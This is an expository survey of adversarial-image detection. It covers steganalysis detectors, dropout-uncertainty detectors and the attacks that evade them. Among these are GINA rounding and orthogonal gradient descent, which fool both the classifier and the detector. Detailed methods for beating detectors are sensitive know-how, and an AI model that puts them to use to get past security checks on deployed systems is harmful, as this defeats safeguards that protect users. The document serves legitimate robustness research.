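The weighted version of SPAM multiplies the transition probabilities by the values of P for the four pixels involved. In the ordinary rich model, each sequence of four residuals adds 1 to its count. In the weighted version, it adds the largest of the four values of P, so a sequence with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 adds 0.8, while one with four values of 0.1 adds 0.1.

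A detector in use doesn't have the original image, so it has to compute the map from one that an attacker may have altered. Liu and colleagues report that the maps for an image and its adversarial version are quite similar. The weighting also requires access to the classifier, and for C&W it requires 100 optimisation runs per image, which would come to eight million runs for all 80,000 natural and adversarial images in their experiment.

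A map of likely changes is useful against DeepFool and C&W because they change some pixels much more than others. This reasoning fits FGSM less well, because FGSM changes every value equally, however small the gradient is. Any improvement in detecting FGSM must therefore have another cause, possibly the information the weights give the detector about the classifier's gradients.

### Results on 40,000 ImageNet images

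Liu and colleagues attacked VGG-16 on 40,000 ImageNet images, split into 25,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacks could aim for any wrong label. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images each detector caught and, after the slash, the percentage of natural images it wrongly flagged. FGSM and BIM have a budget of two grey levels out of 255, the smallest tested.

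| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.3 / 5.1 | 94.1 / 6.0 | 84.8 / 14.5 | 67.8 / 30.4 |
| Weighted SPAM | 97.0 / 2.8 | 96.4 / 2.9 | 86.3 / 11.3 | 83.0 / 19.8 |
| SRM | 97.9 / 2.4 | 97.0 / 3.3 | 94.9 / 5.6 | 90.9 / 11.9 |
| Weighted SRM | 98.1 / 1.9 | 97.2 / 2.9 | 95.3 / 5.0 | 93.4 / 7.7 |

On FGSM, every method except plain SPAM was more than 97% accurate at all budgets from two to eight levels, and plain SPAM was 94% to 97% accurate. C&W was the hardest attack to detect. Accuracy on it, averaged over natural and adversarial images, rose from about 69% with SPAM to 93% with the weighted rich model. An earlier detector that uses patterns of activity in the classifier's late layers was only 53% accurate on C&W.

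These results on minimal attacks are much better than those of frequency detectors that use only the image. The unweighted rich model also uses only the image, and its F1 score on C&W works out at about 90%. Lorenz and colleagues' random forest, which used Fourier magnitudes, mostly stayed near 50%. The two groups attacked different classifiers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that relations between neighbouring pixels contain evidence that is lost in Fourier magnitudes.

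Even so, a false-positive rate of 7.7% is high for most uses. If one image in 10,000 were a C&W attack, only about one in 820 of the weighted rich model's flags would be correct.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on that attack alone. They suggest that a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could run a set of detectors, one for each well-known attack. But a system that rejected every image flagged by at least one of the four weighted rich-model detectors would wrongly reject between 7.7% and 17.5% of natural images, depending on how much the false alarms overlapped. An attack outside the set might still get through.

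The method also works poorly on small images, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for MNIST and CIFAR-10. SPAM calculates three differences from each group of four adjacent pixels. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image contains 32 × 29 = 928 horizontal groups, fewer than three for each of the 343 table entries. At 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for VGG-16, a channel contains 49,504 groups, or about 144 per entry. The probabilities from the small image are therefore very noisy, and the changes an attack causes are hard to separate from chance.

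Another advantage, according to Liu and colleagues, is that Carlini and Wagner's attack can't be applied directly to SPAM and SRM. The attack evades detector networks by following their gradients, but SPAM and SRM count whole-number differences and don't use a neural network. Liu and colleagues left evasion as an open problem, and Bryniarski and colleagues later evaded SPAM with a gradient attack.

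### A network built to find hidden messages

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, repeated the test with newer attacks and detectors. The classifier was EfficientNet-b0, a more recent ImageNet network. They used 17,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, and attacked only images that the classifier labelled correctly.

One of the detectors was SRNet, an existing convolutional network for steganalysis. Ordinary image classifiers repeatedly pool neighbouring values, which makes them less sensitive to small shifts but also averages away faint noise. Steganalysis networks avoid pooling where it would destroy that noise. A network can also respond to a trace in one small area, whereas SPAM and SRM summarise the whole image in one set of statistics.

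Bonnet and colleagues compared SRNet with the original SRM, computed from brightness alone, and with a colour version of SRM that has 18,157 features. They trained all three on 15,651 pairs of natural and FGSM images, then tested them on four attacks. DDN is a fast attack that searches for a small L2 change and produces whole-number pixel values itself. The table gives the average L2 change, in grey levels, and the percentage of adversarial images that each detector caught with its threshold set for 5% false positives.

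| Attack | Mean L2 | SRM | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| PGD | 84 | 65.0 | 81.2 | 93.3 |
| C&W | 97 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 94.5 |
| DDN | 186 | 79.5 | 91.9 | 94.8 |

They could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' success with SRM and suggested two possible reasons, fainter attacks and the rounding of pixel values.

Bonnet and colleagues' FGSM attack was considerably weaker than Liu and colleagues', because they increased the step only until the label changed. Their L2 of 286 over the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image is a typical change of about 0.7 grey levels per value, while Liu and colleagues' weakest FGSM attack changed every value by two.

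Rounding matters because attacks usually compute fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Liu and colleagues don't mention rounding their adversarial images. If they didn't round them, a detector could have learned to recognise the fractions, which would have made the task too easy.

Although SRNet was trained only on FGSM images, its detection rate was nearly the same on PGD images, which had much fainter perturbations, and slightly higher on C&W images. Perturbation size alone doesn't explain how detectable an attack is, since both rich models detected DDN more often than FGSM even though DDN changed the images less.

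PGD gave the attacker the best chance against this defence. It fooled the classifier on 88.0% of images, and SRNet missed 6.7% of the resulting adversarial images, so about 5.9% of attempts got past both.

### Rounding pixel changes by steganographic cost

Attackers can also use steganography to hide their changes. Bonnet and colleagues did this in the final step of an attack, which converts fractional pixel values to whole numbers. If an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 100.3, ordinary rounding erases the change by returning it to 100. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, showed that ordinary rounding often stops an image from fooling the classifier. It introduced a replacement that keeps the image adversarial while limiting the L2 change. Bonnet and colleagues used that method as their baseline, and the PGD, C&W and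 FGSM results above already include it.

The new version chooses the rounding that is hardest to detect. Let p be the fractional change that the attack wants at one pixel value, and ℓ the whole-number change that the file will contain. The method allows d values of ℓ around p. For p = 0.3, setting d to 2 allows 0 and 1, and setting it to 4 allows −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each option has a steganographic cost w(ℓ), an estimate of how much that change would help a detector. The method picks the option that minimises

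w(ℓ) − λ · g · ℓ

Here g is the rate at which raising a pixel's value favours the wrong class over the right one, and λ is the weight given to fooling the classifier. The formula treats the classifier as linear near the attacked image, so the method can choose each pixel value separately instead of comparing every combination.

That approximation is crude, so the method runs the classifier on each candidate image. If the image fools the classifier, the method tries a smaller λ to improve concealment; otherwise it tries a larger one. The search ends when successive values of λ are close together.

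Bonnet and colleagues tested three ways of setting the costs, all from earlier work on hidden messages.

HILL applies a small filter that responds to irregular texture and gives zero on flat areas, uniform gradients and straight horizontal or vertical edges. The embedding cost of each pixel is the inverse of the filter's response, with some averaging over nearby pixels, so it is high in a clear sky and low in grass.

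MiPod starts from a statistical model in which each pixel has random noise with its own variance, σ². Its cost is

w(ℓ) = ℓ² / σ²

so a change costs less where the image is naturally noisy. Setting the derivative of the combined formula to zero gives the best change before rounding:

ℓ = λgσ² / 2

Suppose two pixel values both have p = 0.3 and λg = 0.2. If the first is in a smooth area with σ² = 1, the best change is 0.1, so the method leaves the value unchanged. If the second is in a textured area with σ² = 16, the best change is 1.6. With d = 2, the method can change this value by at most 1, but with d = 4 it can change it by 2, which lets it put more of the perturbation into texture.

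GINA also coordinates its changes so that neighbouring pixels and colour channels tend to rise or fall together. It divides the image into 12 interleaved grids, four for each colour channel, and rounds the values in one grid at a time, starting with green. For each new value, it averages the changes it has already made nearby, then divides the penalty for any change in the same direction by nine.

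This weakens the evidence that steganalysis uses. In the row from 100 to 104, raising every pixel by 1 left the differences unchanged, while alternately raising and lowering pixels by 1 changed the differences to 1, −3, 1, −3. Rich models for colour images also compare the channels, so changing the channels together should remove some of that evidence too.

### How much the rounding conceals

Bonnet and colleagues applied each method to PGD. The table gives results for the ordinary EfficientNet-b0, with both detectors set to a 5% false-positive rate. The last column is the attack's success rate against the classifier (about 88% throughout) multiplied by SRNet's miss rate.

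| Rounding | Allowed values (d) | Mean L2 | Caught by colour rich model | Caught by SRNet | Fools both classifier and SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| HILL | 2 | 93 | 74.8% | 86.1% | 12.2% |
| HILL | 4 | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% | 12.9% |
| MiPod | 2 | 100 | 74.9% | 84.0% | 14.1% |
| MiPod | 4 | 114 | 72% | 82.6% | 15.3% |
| GINA | 2 | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
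| GINA | 4 | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% | 69.9% |

GINA with four allowed values cut SRNet's detection rate to 20.7%, and 69.9% of attempts fooled both models. (The paper's text gives two allowed values for this result, but its table shows four.) The colour rich model flagged GINA's images less often than natural ones.

HILL and MiPod mostly move changes into textured areas, and that alone helped only a little. GINA's much larger effect suggests that coordinating the changes matters more. The experiment doesn't separate coordination between neighbouring pixels from coordination between colours, so we can't tell which fooled the detectors.

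GINA's images were also harder to detect, although the average L2 change rose from 84 to 232. In most earlier experiments, the fainter perturbations escaped detection. If every change were a single grey level, an L2 of 84 would mean altering about 5% of an image's values, and 232 about 36%. Even at 232, the typical change is only 0.6 grey levels. Bonnet and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible even in the most heavily altered examples that fooled SRNet, but they didn't report a test with viewers.

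The attacker needed full knowledge of the classifier but only general knowledge of what steganalysis detects, and did not need SRNet's parameters. SRNet is a neural network, so an attacker who had its parameters could also use its gradient and would probably do better.

Training the classifier partly on adversarial images helped less than one would expect from Schöttle and colleagues' argument. PGD fooled the adversarially trained EfficientNet on 71.8% of images, down from 88.0%, and needed a larger average change of 112. But SRNet caught only 87.5% of these images, so the share that fooled both models rose from 5.9% to 9.0%. One possible reason is that attacks on adversarially trained classifiers have smoother perturbations, as Yin and colleagues found, and these disturb neighbouring pixels less. Another is that SRNet had been trained only on attacks against the ordinary classifier. With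 GINA, 61.7% of images fooled both models, somewhat below the 69.9% for the ordinary classifier.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, extended careful rounding to JPEG files and found that rounding need not add distortion. The extra distortion with GINA therefore comes from concealing the attack, not from storing it in an image file.

### Retraining the detector

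SRNet's training data included no GINA images, which gave the attacker an advantage. The method for making them is public, so a defender could produce thousands and train SRNet on them. Bonnet and colleagues named this as their next step.

In January 2021 they presented a follow-up, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, at MMForWILD, a workshop on detecting manipulated media. They again concluded that steganographic perturbations are an effective way to evade detectors, so they still considered the attacker ahead. The new abstract was more cautious than the 2020 one, calling the perturbations "less statistically detectable" rather than "statistically undetectable". It gives no detection rate for a retrained SRNet, so it doesn't settle how much of the attacker's lead would survive retraining.

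Research on hidden messages suggests that a detector can recover quickly once it is retrained on examples. *StegGNN* (2026), which introduces a new way to hide messages, retrained SRNet on growing numbers of image pairs, one image with a message and one without. About 100 pairs were enough for more than 95% accuracy. Butora points out in a doctoral dissertation on steganalysis that when a hiding scheme has no statistical model behind it, tests of its security are only as reliable as the detector used. GINA's low detection rates may therefore reflect SRNet's training as much as the images.

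The sender can also adapt to the detectors. Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019) tested this over several rounds in *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*. In each round, the sender attacked the current detectors and kept the version of each image that was hardest for the best detector to classify. This raised the error rate from 7% to 20% for one detector network and from 10% to 23% for a simpler linear detector. The sender gained a lasting advantage, but the detectors still classified most images correctly.

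Adversarial images may not follow the same course as steganography. A sender can lower the risk of detection by hiding a shorter message, but an attacker can't shrink the perturbation below the size needed to fool the classifier. The attacker does have more freedom in choosing the perturbation, which only has to produce the wrong label and doesn't have to carry a message. If adversarial images did follow the same course, retraining the detector would recover much of the detection rate lost to GINA, but probably not all of it.

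## Orthogonal gradient descent: fooling classifier and detector together

Bonnet and colleagues' attacker evaded SRNet without using its gradient. An attacker who does use the detector's gradient has to fool the classifier and the detector in the same search. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues argued that the usual way of combining these two goals often fails even when an image that fools both models exists. They used a better method, orthogonal gradient descent, to break four detectors that had survived earlier tests.

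### Wasted perturbation

Most adaptive attacks add the two goals together. Let L(x) be the classifier's loss for the wrong class t that the attacker wants, so L is small when the classifier favours t. Let g(x) be the detector's score, shifted so that it is above zero when the detector flags the image. The attacker minimises

L(x) + λ · g(x)

within the perturbation budget, where λ sets how much weight the detector gets.

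The attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target label t and the detector's score g is below zero. But in the summed loss, doing very well on one condition can make up for failing the other. The search can therefore keep lowering the detector's score long after the image has passed the detector, while the classifier still outputs the correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste."

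Suppose the search can reach three images. To keep the numbers simple, we replace the loss with m, the highest score among the other classes minus the score of class t. This difference is negative when the classifier predicts t.

| Image | m | g | Sum at λ = 0.1 | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −4 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −39.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.55 | −1 | −5.5 |
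| C | −4 | 0.5 | −3.95 | −3.5 | 1 |

Only B fools both models, but no λ gives it the lowest sum, because its sum is below A's only when λ is less than 0.29 and below C's only when λ is greater than 3.5.

Even when a suitable λ exists, the attacker doesn't know it in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues add that λ has to work at both the start and the end of the search, and in the worst case no single value does. The two gradients may also differ greatly in size, and then the larger one dominates every step.

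Minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses can still work if the weight is well tuned. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, attacked the revised MMD test from Gao and colleagues, which compares batches of images by the classifier's internal features. They added the MMD at every layer to the classifier's loss and tried weights from 0 to 128. With a weight of 1, all the images got their target label, but the test detected 20% of batches of 300. A weight of 32 cut detection to 6%, about the rate of false alarms, and 97% of the images still got their target label. At 128, detection fell to 0.3%, but only 58% of the images fooled the classifier. Someone who tried only a weight of 1 or 128 could have concluded that the test was fairly robust.

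### Working on one model at a time

The first remedy from Bryniarski and colleagues, selective gradient descent, does away with λ. At each step the attacker checks the classifier's answer and follows only one gradient:

- ∇L, if the classifier does not yet answer t
- ∇g, if it does

The attacker moves the image slightly against that gradient, then projects it back into the budget as in ordinary PGD. The gradients' relative sizes no longer matter because the attack never adds them. Carlini and Wagner's combined function G, which turned the classifier and detector into a single network, switched between goals in a similar way. However, they used it to search for the smallest change, which still required tuning the constant c.

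In selective descent, one step can undo part of the previous step's progress when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. Take an image with two pixels, where ∇L is (3, 1) and ∇g is (−2, 1). A step of 0.01 against ∇L changes the pixels by (−0.03, −0.01), which lowers the classifier's loss by 0.10 but raises the detector's score by 0.05. A second step of 0.01, this time against ∇g, lowers the detector's score by 0.05 but raises the loss by 0.05, cancelling half of the first step's reduction in loss.

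### Removing the conflicting part

The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the part of each step that lies along the other model's gradient. While the attacker is working on the classifier, the corrected gradient is

r = ∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

In the example, ∇L · ∇g is −6 + 1 = −5 and ‖∇g‖² is 4 + 1 = 5, so the fraction is −1. The corrected gradient is (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2), which is orthogonal to the detector's gradient because 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0. Moving against the corrected gradient with a step size of 0.01 lowers the classifier's loss by 0.05 and leaves the detector's score unchanged. Once the classifier outputs t, the attacker swaps the roles of L and g.

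The paper's formula gives this result only if the reader reverses the usual order of its projection notation. It subtracts proj_{∇L}(∇g), which normally means the projection of ∇g onto ∇L. That projection is (−1.5, −0.5), and subtracting it from (3, 1) gives (4.5, 1.5), which points in the same direction as the original gradient. The attacker would then be running selective descent with a longer step. But the paper states that the corrected gradient is orthogonal to ∇g, so the intended meaning is clear.

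The correction is equivalent to choosing a new λ at every step so that the other model's score stays constant. In the example, that λ is 1. The score stays constant only for small steps, because both gradients change as the image changes. Clipping the image to the perturbation budget can also change the score.

The correction can also remove a useful part of the step. If the detector's gradient were (2, 1), a step against (3, 1) would help fool both models. Orthogonal descent would reduce (3, 1) to (0.2, −0.4), about a seventh of its length, and lose nearly all of that shared progress. So neither remedy is always better.

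### Success at 5% false positives

Bryniarski and colleagues report the success rate at 5% false positives, or SR@5. They set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of natural images. They then measure the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the target class and the detector passes the image. If 95 of 100 attempts produce the target class and the detector flags ten of those, SR@5 is 85%.

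The measure gives a single number for success against both the classifier and the detector at a usable threshold, which an AUC does not do. Each target is chosen at random from the wrong classes, which makes the attack harder than producing any wrong label. The paper also reports SR@50, the success rate at a threshold so strict that the detector rejects half of all natural images.

### A classifier and its wavelet twin

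Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, built a detector that compares two classifiers. They argued that adversarial images, unlike natural ones, are very sensitive to changes in the highly curved parts of the boundary between classes. A second classifier with a slightly different boundary should therefore agree with the first on natural images but often disagree on adversarial ones.

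They created the different boundary with wavelets. A wavelet transform describes an image by averages and local differences at several scales. The simplest one turns the row of pixels 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 into the average of each pair, 0.65 and 0.3, and half the difference within each pair, 0.05 and 0. Repeating the step on the averages gives a coarser scale. Each wavelet number describes one place in the image, unlike a Fourier wave, which runs across the whole image.

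The twin has the same structure as the original classifier, with a layer in front that applies a weighted wavelet transform. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) runs an image through both and takes the difference between their outputs for each class:

Sᵢ = fᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x)

where f is the original classifier and h is the twin. Suppose there are three classes. For a natural image, the outputs might be (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.86, 0.09, 0.05), with differences of only 0.04, −0.04 and 0. For an adversarial image they might be (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) and (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), with differences of −0.40, 0.40 and 0. SID uses these differences to decide whether the image is adversarial.

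An attacker unaware of the detector has no reason to fool the twin, but an informed attacker can. The wavelet transform is a set of weighted sums and the twin is an ordinary network, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the pixels. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked SID on CIFAR-10 using the original code and trained models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

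| Attack | ε = 0.01, SR@5 | ε = 0.01, SR@50 | ε = 0.031, SR@5 | ε = 0.031, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |

The original evaluation implied a success rate of at most 9% at ε = 0.01. (A caption in the paper gives 91% for the new attack, which matches the selective version.) At ε = 0.031, or 8/255, 98.4% of the orthogonal attack's images would pass SID even if its threshold were set to reject half of all natural images, so almost all of them scored lower than the median natural image. The update rule helps explain these low scores, because once the classifier outputs t, the attack keeps lowering the detector's score even after it falls below the threshold.

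The attacks also broke the Honeypot defence, which trains the classifier to lure attackers into recognisable perturbations, and Dense Layer Analysis, which looks for unusual activity inside the classifier. Against Dense Layer Analysis at ε = 0.01, selective descent succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal descent only 37%. This may be because the classifier's and detector's gradients often pointed in similar directions, so the orthogonal correction discarded useful movement, but the paper doesn't test this.

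### Making SPAM's counts differentiable

SPAM, the steganalysis method that counts how often one difference between neighbouring pixels follows another, needed more preparation because a count has no useful gradient. A difference that rises from 2.2 to 2.3 still counts as a 2, so the derivative is zero, and the count changes suddenly when the difference reaches 3.

Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the count with a sum that changes smoothly. For each pair of consecutive differences, a mask checks whether the first rounds down to y and the second rounds down to x. The approximate count is

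N(x, y) = (1/x) · (sum of the second differences in all the pairs that pass the mask)

Each second difference in the sum is close to x, so dividing by x makes each pair contribute about 1. Suppose x is 2 and the sum includes three pairs, with second differences of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. The true count is 3, and the approximation is 6.6 / 2 = 3.3. Raising any of these differences by 0.1 raises the approximation by 0.05, so the attacker has a gradient. Dividing each approximate count by the total for its y turns the counts into the transition probabilities that SPAM uses.

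The gradient only roughly reflects how the true count changes. As a difference rises from 2 towards 3, the approximation grows, while the true count stays level and then drops. The printed formula also divides by zero when x is 0, the most common difference in smooth areas, so code must handle that case separately.

The attacker also needs a gradient for the classifier that takes SPAM features as input. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced Liu and colleagues' ensemble of Fisher discriminants with a three-layer neural network trained on SPAM features, then backpropagated through the network and the approximate counts to the pixels. They ran only the orthogonal attack because the detector could process only one image per second.

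At ε = 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels, SR@5 rose from a reported 3% to 98.8%, and at 8/255 it was 100%. SR@50 was 54% and 62% at the two budgets, much lower than for SID, because the attack could seldom lower an image's score below the original photograph's. With an AUC of about 0.5, the detector still failed completely, because if it cannot separate adversarial images from natural ones, a threshold that passes 95% of natural images will also pass about 95% of adversarial ones.

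The 3% starting point makes the improvement look larger than it was. It matches SPAM's miss rate for FGSM at eight grey levels, the easiest attack to detect among those Liu and colleagues tested at that perturbation size. Plain SPAM had already missed about a third of C&W images, even though it wrongly flagged far more than 5% of natural ones.

### Can hand-made features hide the gradient?

As Liu and colleagues said, nobody could apply the existing attack on detector networks directly to SPAM, which has no gradient. This makes adversarial images harder to find by that method, but they may still exist. Liu and colleagues had cited work on overcoming defences that hide a network's gradient. GINA, the rounding method that changes neighbouring pixels together, had also evaded a colour rich model without using the detector's gradient.

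The success against SPAM is strong evidence that its features can be fooled, but it leaves part of the original defence untested. Bryniarski and colleagues write that they attacked the "original, non-differentiable detector", but they also say they did not rebuild the ensemble, so the detector they fooled was probably their own network reading exact counts. Their formulas also describe a simpler version of SPAM, in which each difference depends on one earlier difference. The version that Liu and colleagues tested used two, which gives the detector more evidence. The paper also doesn't mention rounding the attacked images to whole grey levels, which would be necessary to save them as ordinary files.

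The ensemble itself would probably not hinder an attacker much. Each discriminant is a weighted sum, which has a simple gradient, and the attacker could average the sums instead of counting the votes.

A bigger gap in the evaluation is the Spatial Rich Model, which Bryniarski and colleagues didn't attack because they judged that it follows the same principle as SPAM and brings only a marginal benefit. That is fair for FGSM at eight grey levels, where the rich model caught 99.0% of attacks and SPAM caught 97.1%, but on C&W the rich model did far better. An attacker would also have to control about fifty times as many features, correcting some without disturbing others. The rich model also rounds and counts, so the same kind of approximation should supply a gradient, but we can't infer from the SPAM result how often the attack would succeed or how much distortion it would need.

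All four attacks also assumed full knowledge of both models. Someone who sees only the final answers would need a substitute for each.

### Retraining against the new attacks

*PAD* (2023), a study of malware detection, extends orthogonal gradient descent beyond images, listing it among three ways to attack a classifier that has a detector.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) used both attacks to test and then retrain detector networks. Six detectors were trained on PGD images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet. Every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD at a budget of 16/255. Under the orthogonal attack, most had an AUC of 0.00, meaning they rated practically every adversarial image as less suspicious than the natural images. The attack's average SR@5 was 84% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two datasets.

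Their selective attack differs slightly from the original. It includes the classifier's loss only while the classifier is still right, and the detector's loss only while the detector still flags the image. It therefore works on both models when neither is fooled yet, and it avoids the original rule's wasted effort on a detector that the image has already passed.

Lapid and colleagues then trained each detector for 20 more passes through the data. Every batch contained natural images and new orthogonal attacks on the current detector. They didn't change the classifier, so its accuracy on natural images couldn't fall as it often does in adversarial training. Afterwards, SR@5 was zero for most detectors and never above 6%, even for the selective attack, which they hadn't used in training.

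These figures probably overstate the improvement. When Lapid and colleagues varied the perturbation budget, attacks generally succeeded less often at larger budgets, and SR@5 reached 17% for some settings. Since a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, the attack at 16/255 must have failed to find some adversarial images within its limit. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps, which they took as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that retraining had made the gradient less useful to the attacker, in which case a different search might still succeed.

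Training on adaptive attacks also helped Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, though much less. A joint PGD attack evaded it 99.8% of the time without such training and 53.8% of the time with it. The 53.8% figure is a minimum, because a better search could find more images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

Many evaluations still combine both goals in one objective. *GraphRectify* uses four attacks, including a 100-step version of PGD that keeps the best image found so far, and each combines a classifier term with a detector term. More steps don't prevent wasted perturbation if the objective rewards it. Running selective and orthogonal descent as well would be a quick check. On a single GPU, Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes for their CIFAR-10 attacks and a few hours for ImageNet. However, they warn against applying their method blindly, since a new detector may need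 an attack designed around its own weaknesses.

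## Prediction entropy and dropout uncertainty

A defender can also look for signs of an attack in the classifier's output. An adversarial image supposedly lies far from the training data, so a network that mislabels it should at least spread its probability over several classes. Prediction entropy measures that spread, and a defender can compute it without a second model or access to the network's layers.

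### Confident mistakes

Fooling a network often makes it more confident. Most attacks lower the true class's probability or raise that of a chosen wrong class, and many continue after the label has changed. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that this also tends to lower the prediction's entropy, because the probabilities must add to 1.

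An attacker who uses C&W can even choose the entropy. Suppose two classes share nearly all the probability, and the wrong one leads by a margin of κ in raw score. Its probability is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ))

When κ = 0, the classes tie and the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.28 bits at κ = 3 and 0.06 bits at κ = 5.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which class has which probability. If a network assigns a photograph of a cat 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and assigns an altered version 0.05 for cat and 0.95 for dog, both predictions have the same entropy. No entropy threshold can separate the two images, so the test only works when the attack makes the network's predictions more or less confident than usual.

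### Ambiguity and disagreement

Smith and Gal argue that a detector should measure only part of the entropy, because a prediction can be spread out for two reasons. The image may be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, in which case more training data wouldn't help. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Or the image may be so unlike the training data that networks which fit that data equally well disagree about it, which is called epistemic uncertainty. If adversarial images lie far from natural ones, they should cause this disagreement, while ambiguous natural images should not.

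To tell the two apart, the defender collects several predictions for the same image from slightly different networks. The entropy of the average prediction then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The average entropy measures ambiguity, and the mutual information measures disagreement between the networks. The mutual information equals how much one would expect to learn about which network is right from the image's true label.

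Suppose a two-class model gives two sampled predictions for an image, (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction on its own has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. If both predictions for another image are (0.5, 0.5), their average and each prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. The entropy of the average is the same for both images, but the mutual information is higher for the first because its sampled predictions disagree.

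Smith and Gal tested this difference on MNIST by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Blending their compressed versions inside an autoencoder gives a plausible digit somewhere between the two originals. Blending their pixels directly superimposes the two digits, giving an image unlike anything in the training data. Entropy rose in both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear, but mutual information stayed roughly level for the plausible digits and peaked for the superimposed ones. The same difference appeared in 3,000 images halfway between randomly chosen digits of different classes. An entropy detector would therefore wrongly flag an ambiguous digit that a mutual-information detector would pass.

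Neither measure reliably detects confident mistakes. An attack that makes every sampled network confident in the same wrong class drives the entropy of the average prediction towards zero, and mutual information, which can't exceed that entropy, falls with it.

### The dropout detector

Feinman and colleagues built the best-known detector of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They got their different networks from dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero. Dropout normally runs only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. The detector leaves it on afterwards, so each pass of the same image through the network gives a slightly different prediction.

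For L passes with predictions F₁(x) to F_L(x), the detector's score is

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ Fᵣ(x)‖²

U is the average squared length of the predictions minus the squared length of their average. This equals the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. If all the predictions are the same, U is zero. For the two predictions (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), U is 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48.

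Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector, found that any L above 20 gave similar results, and used 30. With a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images and wrongly flagged under 1% of natural ones. That threshold is fairly strict, since a network that predicts (0.6, 0.4) half the time and (0.4, 0.6) the other half already reaches it.

The score looks improvised, but Smith and Gal showed that it approximates mutual information. With natural logarithms, and with p̄ⱼ as the average probability of class j, the mutual information is

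Σⱼ [ mean(pⱼ ln pⱼ) − p̄ⱼ ln p̄ⱼ ]

Near p = 1, ln p is close to p − 1. Substituting this turns each p ln p into p² − p. The −p terms cancel, because the average of the probabilities is p̄ⱼ by definition, which leaves

Σⱼ [ mean(pⱼ²) − p̄ⱼ² ]

This is U, which approximates the mutual information only roughly when predictions differ widely. For the two contradictory predictions above, the mutual information is 0.64 in these units and U is 0.48. For the closer predictions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), both are 0.020.

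Unlike most of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined, this one did well against their attack when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. It caught 75% of C&W images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, although they didn't report a false-positive rate for either test. The detector probably caught these images because a basic C&W attack stops just past the boundary between two classes. Dropout moves that boundary slightly on every pass, so the image doesn't always fall on the same side and the predictions vary.

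### Evading dropout

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack reused the combined function that had worked against a separate detector network, but replaced that network's score with U(x) − τ, where τ is the dropout detector's threshold. The dropout detector still caught 60% of the attack's images.

The attack failed because U depends on probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude where raw scores vary by about one order of magnitude. As a result, no single value of C&W's constant c works throughout the search. With two classes, a probability p changes with the gap between their raw scores at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.105 at a gap of 2 and about 2,300 times smaller, 0.000045, at a gap of 10.

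Their next attack left U out altogether. They fixed the random choices in advance to get K ordinary networks, each with different units switched off, and added up the usual C&W losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

If an image gets the target label from every one of many fixed networks, a new random one will probably give the same label.

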